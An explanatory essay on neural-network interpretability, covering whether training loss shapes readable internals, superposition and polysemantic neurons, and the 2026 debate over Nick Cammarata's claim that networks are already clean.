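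Training can also produce quite different solutions that no simple remixing connects. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then received the same further training. After 10,000 updates, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but a measure of the difference between their internals remained well above zero. The two networks still disagreed on 2.7% of cases. Since each was wrong on only about 1.5%, they can't have shared many mistakes.

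Gradient descent can consistently reach the same kind of solution among equivalent ones, even if it isn't the one a person would find easiest to follow. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied networks that learn to output their input unchanged. The obvious solution is for every layer to copy its input, but gradient descent often produced layers that each changed their input considerably, with the changes cancelling out. The solutions had the same characteristic form even when training started from different weights.

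### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel shows what that neuron computes. A person can therefore see the network's entire output and what every neuron inside it computes, which is impossible with a language model.

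The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites, and the software produced the next 15 by randomly altering the networks that generated those favourites, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors often had no target in mind and could continue from pictures others had published. To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it on the colours of all 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked identical.

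The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides match only in the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is *fractured* because the network computes one thing in several disconnected places, as it does with the two halves of the face. It is *entangled* because things that should be independent affect one another. In a network trained the same way to draw an apple, for instance, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

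They tested this by varying one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another produced a wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, every weight produced meaningless distortions.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly along some rotated set of axes, a possibility the loan example raises. When they redrew the hidden layers along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, the patterns looked only slightly tidier. They also varied the weights along random directions, which avoids favouring any one set of axes, and saw the same contrast between the two skulls. Networks with only ReLU neurons were disorderly too.

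So an orderly solution existed for all three pictures Kumar and colleagues studied (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), but gradient descent didn't find it for any of them. Scoring only outputs may not be the reason, because Picbreeder's visitors also judged only the pictures. The two methods differed in how they reached the picture. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, well before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it, whereas gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary software, given a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, produced much more bloated networks than the originals. Having a single fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent.

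Changes to the network or the training can recover part of the order. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised the remaining weights and trained it again. Some symmetrical, reusable parts appeared. They also took a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343. This also produced more orderly parts, while three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not. The best number of layers differed for each picture, and results were worse with more or fewer.

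Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead:

L = L_task + λ × L_aux

L_task is the usual prediction error. L_aux measures how badly a small second network reconstructs the first network's activations after compressing them through a narrow layer, which is easier when the activations follow regular patterns. The butterfly networks became visibly more symmetrical inside, though not with every set of starting weights, and they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. But on a different task, division modulo 97, regularity seemed to help. A small transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to get at least 99% of unseen problems right with the usual training, which penalizes large weights, and 8,000 with the best version of the new loss.

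Orderly internals may also affect how well a network keeps its existing abilities when it learns something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies this in matched pairs of evolved and trained networks. As the title indicates, the orderly networks lose less of what they could already do, a difference that does not show up in the original loss.

It is unclear how far findings from these small networks apply to large ones. A network trained to draw a single skull has no other examples, so little in its data favors representing symmetry as a general property of faces. Language models train on many examples of the same regularities. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might unify the fractured representations, and that the design of modern models may already help.

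Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its correct answers cannot show whether it had one general procedure or a larger collection of special ones. The skulls prove that a network can produce perfect outputs while being disordered inside, but they don't show how common that disorder is in language models.

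### Signals that people do not perceive

A loss also does not distinguish between signals people recognise and signals they cannot see. Suppose y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and f(x) is a number computed from the pixels, shifted so that its average is zero. If the average of y × f(x) is above zero, then f helps tell cats from dogs. It could measure the shape of the ears or a faint texture no person has ever noticed, and gradient descent can use either to lower the loss.

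Andrew Ilyas and co-authors tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and co-authors proposed that many of these alterations change *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny, well-chosen change can reverse. Researchers had usually assumed that the alterations exploit meaningless quirks.

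In one experiment, researchers altered the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and labeled it accordingly. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels looked nonsensical to a person. A new network trained only on these photographs still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations that turned a dog into a "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that are also associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

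In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly accurate network that was also harder to fool. This suggested that fragility came partly from the data, not only from the training method.

Later work narrowed the claim. In a set of replies in the journal *Distill* in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the mislabelled images and contributed to the 63%. In a stricter version by Ilyas and co-authors, every class received one fixed wrong label, so any leaked features would have misled the new network, but it still got about 44% right. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples are just quirks. In 2023, Ang Li and co-authors found that non-robust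 features lost much of their usefulness for networks trained without labels, so these features look more like shortcuts suited to one kind of training than like general facts about cats.

The main finding held up in this narrower form. Some of the signals that lower the loss have no names because people don't perceive them, which makes it harder to understand a network by naming its features.

A network can also reach a low loss without learning a rule that people would find obvious. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a network learned to separate points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid that was wrong along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points, though too few for random sampling to find. Classifying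 points by their distance from the centre would have been simple and correct, but the network's loss was already close to zero without that rule.

### The tendencies of gradient descent

Gradient descent tends to favor some solutions over others with the same loss. Suppose a linear model is trained on a single record, with inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly. The gradient for one record is always a multiple of its inputs, so weights that start at zero can only move along the direction (1, 2). They end at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss does not penalize large weights.

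People call this kind of tendency a simplicity bias. It helps explain why networks with more weights than training examples can still predict new cases well. There is no equally general theorem for deep networks, but Nasim Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found in experiments that they tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

However, "simple" has a particular meaning here. A person would probably prefer the weights 0 and 2.5 because that rule uses only one input, but gradient descent uses both. The bias can also favor a simple function without making the network's way of computing it simple. In the ReLU version of the skull, hidden neurons contained erratic, rapidly varying patterns that cancelled out by the final layer, leaving a clean picture.

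Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found better evidence of internal order. They generated text from five hidden processes running side by side. Each combination of the five outputs became one token, so the vocabulary had 432 ordinary tokens and no sign of the five parts. Tracking one process takes two numbers. A network could track all five separately with 10 numbers, or track every combination of their states with 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Small transformers trained only on next-token prediction ended up using about 10 dimensions and kept the five processes in separate, perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Larger transformers, with enough room for all 242, gave similar results.

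They then made the processes interact, so that tracking them separately gave worse predictions. The transformers still separated the processes early in training, then gradually used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. This is a very small-scale example of premise 2. Gradient descent favoured an orderly arrangement that the loss had not specified, but further training undid some of it because it made predictions worse.

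### When good prediction requires structure

The data can also push a network towards order. Suppose a borrower is either stable, with a 10% chance of missing any payment, or struggling, with a 60% chance. A lender who starts out thinking the two equally likely would predict a missed payment with probability 0.35. After seeing one missed payment, the lender should put the probability that she is struggling at

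(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

and should predict another missed payment with probability 0.53. Nobody ever observes "struggling". But a good predictor needs some quantity that does the work of the 0.86, and it has to update that quantity after every payment. A *belief state* is such a set of probabilities over the hidden states of a process.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Adam Shai and co-authors, reports a search for belief states in small transformers trained on tokens from artificial processes with known hidden states. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. In one of the processes, the beliefs that follow from all possible token sequences form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and co-authors calculated this fractal in advance,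 then found a flat projection of the final residual stream that closely matched it. The match was closer when the loss was lower.

This is the best reply to the claim that the loss leaves a network's internals completely open. The loss still scores only outputs, as premise 1 states, but on this data a network cannot get the best score without information equivalent to the belief state. The optimal prediction doesn't determine how the network stores or computes that information. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate stages form fractals related to, but different from, those of an ideal predictor, and they connect the difference to the constraints of the transformer design.

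There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden process in the 2024 experiments determined the entire toy language, and that a transformer that can track beliefs in such a language does not necessarily track them in a natural one. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A group can form such a shape just because its features cover different kinds of context, so the search also tested whether position within the shape helped with prediction and whether changing that position had the expected effect. Only one group passed both tests.

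### Whether different networks converge

If the data impose structure, networks that learn from the same world might end up alike. In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They supported it by comparing which inputs two models treat as similar.

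Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways model size can inflate these comparisons. Measures that use the distances between all pairs of inputs show some similarity even for unrelated representations, and this chance similarity grows with layer width. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high match by chance.

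To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only similarity above these chance values. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the similarity in nearest neighbours remained. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a beagle next to other beagles, but at different distances from a teapot.

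The dispute over convergence has continued. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend in overall geometry, and that wider convergence therefore remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models, since they might also share spurious correlations.

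Some local agreement seems well established. Good prediction alone does not guarantee it, because Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical outputs can arrange their inputs very differently. One possible explanation comes from their result about noise in the weights. If training favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, it would also favour arrangements that reflect the task.

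### Whether people can follow the shared structure

Convergence would help people understand networks, since an explanation of one model might carry over to others, but it would not make any of them readable. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the two versions of the loan network would match perfectly on measures that compare distances or neighbours, even though an engineer could name the units in only one of them.

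In the belief-state experiments, Shai and co-authors could recognise the fractal because they had built the process and calculated what to look for. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English, so even if a language model tracked them accurately, in an arrangement that every other model shares, researchers might still be unable to identify them.

Board games and puzzles fall in between, because people know the rules but not how a network will organise them. Kumar and colleagues discuss a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found that its activations encoded the state of the board, which nobody had given it. Further analysis suggested that it worked out the board state using many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person can read any one of these rules but probably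 couldn't keep them all in mind.

A study of Sudoku gave a more encouraging result. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions. The network organised information by rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the puzzle's rules apply, rather than cell by cell, as they note a human analyst would expect. In the last MLP layer, they found a small group of neurons that each detect when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and then promote that digit. Sudoku players know this rule, but an analyst who looked only for a cell-by-cell representation would have missed the information these neurons use to apply it.

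## Whether networks pack unrelated concepts into shared neurons

Each of the Sudoku neurons does one job that a player can name, but many neurons in other networks seem to do several unrelated jobs. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, where one neuron responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

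Shared neurons make a network's decisions harder to explain. Suppose a bank's engineers find a neuron that rises with missed payments, and switching it off turns a refusal into an approval. If the same neuron also rises with certain job titles, they can't tell which counted against the applicant. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples in language models of both neurons with a single meaning and features that share neurons.

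The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them. If this is right, it provides a mechanism for premise 2, because training would mix features within neurons precisely when doing so improves prediction.

### Why sharing can lower the error

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Such a network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to rebuild the original:

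output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared difference between the output and x. In a simple example with three features and two dimensions, each feature is present (value 1) with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise absent (value 0). Elhage and colleagues varied the value of present features between 0 and 1, but the same effect occurs with a fixed value.

One option is to give each feature its own direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart and b set to zero. The network rebuilds a feature by measuring how far h points in that feature's direction. A unit vector along one feature's direction scores 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two.

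| Features present | Totals before ReLU | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)³ |
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3p(1 − p)² |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 3p²(1 − p) |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | p³ |

A feature that appears alone comes out exactly right, because ReLU removes the two negative totals. Errors arise only when features appear together, and the expected error is

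1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

The other option is to store two features cleanly, one per dimension, and always guess the third at its average value, p. Its expected error is the variance of the third feature, p(1 − p). Packing all three has the lower error when

1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³ < p(1 − p)

which simplifies to (3p − 1)(p + 2) < 0, so packing wins whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1 the packed network's error is 0.0165 and the clean one's is 0.09. At p = 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.5625 for packing and 0.25 for the clean version.

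The result depends on ReLU. Without it, a feature that appears alone would produce −0.5 in each of the other two outputs, and the packed network's expected error would be 1.5p + 1.5p², which is larger than p(1 − p) for every p. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Two features can also share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. ReLU separates them unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the error is 2. If each feature is present with probability p, the expected error is therefore 2p², which is lower than the p(1 − p) from ignoring the second feature when p is below 1/3. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 1/12, because it adds error on the more important feature to represent the less important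 one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem and found that they switched sharply between ignoring the extra feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

In a larger test, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks again stored more features as the features became rarer. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of rarity, and triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons also appeared. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

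Still, the toy model is a clear example of premise 2. The loss does not explicitly reward packing, but when features are rare enough, the packed arrangement has lower error and training produces it. Most things a language model has to represent are much rarer than one in three. Any particular city or person appears in a tiny fraction of all text, so the potential gain from packing is large. A language model also has more room for packing than the toy model's plane, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions.

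Someone who knew the three directions in the packed network could still usually tell which feature was present. An analyst who looks at one unit at a time loses that information, so researchers began training sparse autoencoders to search for the directions.

### Superposition and the fall of the loss with width

Superposition may also help explain why larger models predict better. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Using the same toy model, they produced networks with a lot of superposition or very little by varying how strongly training penalised large weights.

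With little superposition, a network stores only the most common features, so most of its error comes from the features it leaves out. As the network gets wider, this error falls at a rate that depends on how many rare features there are and how rare they are. The error follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the network represents nearly every feature, and most of the error comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves it. The error from interference therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequencies.

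Liu, Liu and Gore then tested open language models, treating tokens as the features. A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the residual stream of the models they studied has at most several thousand dimensions. The overlaps between the token vectors were about as large as the theory predicts, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. If they are right, much of the gain from widening a model comes from reducing the overlap between features, and a network without superposition would predict much worse at the same width.

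However, this evidence mostly concerns the last step, where the model turns its residual stream into token probabilities. Models are designed with more tokens than dimensions, so some overlap there is unavoidable. The evidence does not show whether neurons in the MLP layers are shared in the same way.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. The rotated version of the loan network shows another cause. It had two features and two hidden units, so it did not need to pack features together, yet each unit mixed income with missed payments. The post also describes features that do not correspond to directions, and compositional representations with no separate underlying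 features.

The toy model is also not a direct test of whether neurons are packed. Its hidden layer applies no activation function to h, so rotating W leaves its output unchanged: (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW for any rotation R. The two hidden dimensions are therefore an arbitrary choice of axes, as in the linear loan network, and Elhage and colleagues would not normally call them neurons. Most of their results show packing in a space that resembles the residual stream. They also show that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition, which is closer to what MLP neurons do. Concluding that the neurons of a large language model are packed still requires a further argument.

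For several years the field mostly accepted that argument, with the cat-and-car neuron as the standard illustration.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the InceptionV1 examples famous, so he was partly correcting himself. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

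Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 gives the details in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers had studied the neuron mainly by synthesising the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training photographs contain many cats and dogs, so the synthetic images picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata changed the method so that the synthetic images stayed closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. He also looked at what drives it in the negative direction, which includes balls, wheels and round faces. Fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activate it.

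The fireboats are the most convincing evidence. Someone can always invent a shape that cats and cars have in common, but a label that also covers flames and sprays of water is harder to dismiss as one made up to fit two examples.

The second famous case was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a group of dog neurons. The 2020 paper presented this as superposition, in which the network stored the car signal in those unrelated neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he has never seen a second circuit of this kind. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many photographed cars and dogs do.

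Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version easily interpretable. Even if his judgements are generous, the result matters for the argument about prediction-first training, because in this case good prediction did not require giving up interpretability. Neither version was trained to be interpretable, and architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn seem to have made the network easier to read as a side effect.

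He tested superposition most directly by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch, 雷峰网 reports. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. If a shortage of neurons leads networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the ten neurons should have become arbitrary mixtures. Instead, each detected a broader but recognisable kind of feature. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that detected curves at particular angles.

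This is good evidence that networks can respond to a shortage of neurons by merging similar features, but it is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. The features in the toy model are independent, so there are no similar ones to merge. Packing also helps the toy model only when features are rare, whereas curves and edges appear in almost every photograph. A fairer test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer that represents thousands of rare, unrelated things.

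Other work on the same network also complicates Cammarata's reading. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers, which people already considered readable. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and were not apparent from individual neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata replied that features from sparse autoencoders respond to a much wider range of things than the original neurons do, so the method may have created some of this structure. It could have revealed real structure in some features and created it in others.

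### How many neurons in a language model have one job

Cammarata's estimates differ most from earlier ones for language models. He recalls that in a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that his own project at OpenAI that year could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

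In these models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. This makes the estimate weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy model's opposite pairs, a single dimension carries two unrelated features, one on each side of zero. A count by poles would score the pair as two clean poles, even though it is a case of superposition. That might be fair for someone reading the network, since the sign shows which feature is present.

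The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general, so its score depends on how weak a response the analyst counts. An automated tool had assigned this neuron some unrelated jobs because it analyzed only the text before each firing and missed that the next word was often "boat". Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously and calls the audits behind the 90% preliminary.

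He thinks much of what still looks like unrelated jobs results from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

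This idea is risky because a determined person can connect almost any two things through enough steps. 雷峰网 describes a neuron whose response starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and extends along one route to round objects, and along another to dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step is reasonable, and Cammarata can point to the order in which the stages appeared in training. But knowing this does little to help an engineer predict what else will activate the neuron. A description has to be tested on text that the person or program writing it has not seen.

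In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, carried out such tests at Goodfire. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. A second model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these simulated values for the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Finally, the second model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

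The second result is the most informative, because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model the description captures. The 95% is less impressive, because a description such as "missed payments" makes it easy to tell a debt collector's letter from a recipe or a football report. Telling that letter from one thanking a customer for always paying on time would be harder, and more useful to the bank.

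Tigges and colleagues also defined a neuron's role by which other neurons drive it and how later parts of the model use its output. They did not rely on whether two texts are about the same thing, because that depends on where an analyst draws the boundary between concepts. By their measure, most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were still polysemantic. The results are clearest for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which account for most of its influence.

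### What it means to remove 92% of the activations

In the same study's most quoted result, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, chosen separately for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP step contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons between them, so removing 92.2% meant keeping the 320 that were most active.

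The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the original procedure left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, including this one. When the shared expert is counted, the original procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The result still holds, but it is less dramatic, and it is uncertain whether the comparison across model sizes means that larger models are simpler.

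inneratom-ai also found that the router deserves some of the credit for how selective expert neurons look. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will appear to specialise in code, whatever it does. In two mixture-of-experts models, simply sorting the same tokens into groups by similarity made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends less on which token it is sorting. A test of Cammarata's 90% is also still to come.

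Even the full 92.2% would not count against superposition. Packing works only when few features are present at once, so a network full of packed features should also have only a few important activations at a time. The weak ones could be the interference that the theory predicts, and removing them should then do little harm. The experiment shows that an analyst can concentrate on a few neurons for any one token, but those neurons could still do other things on other tokens.

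testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks a different question about all these results, which is what texts they rest on. People want to understand a network's internals largely so that they can anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts that people write to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works well on web pages and fails on these would be of limited use to someone looking for dangerous behaviour.

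### What a neuron adds to the output

Research on polysemantic neurons has mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes when it fires in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they worked on during a research fellowship at Anthropic. Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

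One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both in text about password cracking and in text about the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", as in the cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based only on when the neuron fires did not mention John.

This approach tests superposition more directly than the sparsity results do. If a neuron used a single output vector for two unrelated concepts, it would add some of both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens,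 so they presumably missed any second concept that it failed to show.

Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An engineer could therefore understand each neuron's contribution but would still have to add up many of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how long such a list has to be for one simple task. Given "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that would preserve this preference while they fixed all the other neurons at their average values. Their score for a circuit C was

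faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything under study fixed at its average. If the whole model prefers "have" by 4 units, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also checked the reverse, that the preference disappears when only the circuit is averaged.

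About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

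In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This is an impressive explanation of how the model gets its answer, but like the 92.2% result, it doesn't show what the same neurons do on other text. A neuron that helps with verb agreement might do something completely different when the model processes a recipe.

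Neurons also work fairly well as practical tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

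### What clean neurons would leave packed

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their objections from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three spoke in October, before Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published measurements that partly answer Potts's complaint.

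They do not answer Hilton, because his 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right. A label for a neuron is only a small part of an explanation. Even if the bank's engineers could label every neuron in their network, they would still have to work out how thousands of activations combined to produce one applicant's refusal. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

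There is also evidence that single neurons can be the wrong units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand when they were based on neurons rather than principal components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata's retraining results suggest that older designs produce messier neurons. The finding may therefore not hold for current models, but it does rule out the claim that neurons are the natural units of every trained network.

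Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile much of this. In a well-trained transformer that is close to its full capacity, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that packing features everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the packing saved. The residual stream also needs the compression much more. Her post is an argument and not a measurement, though she cites one method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

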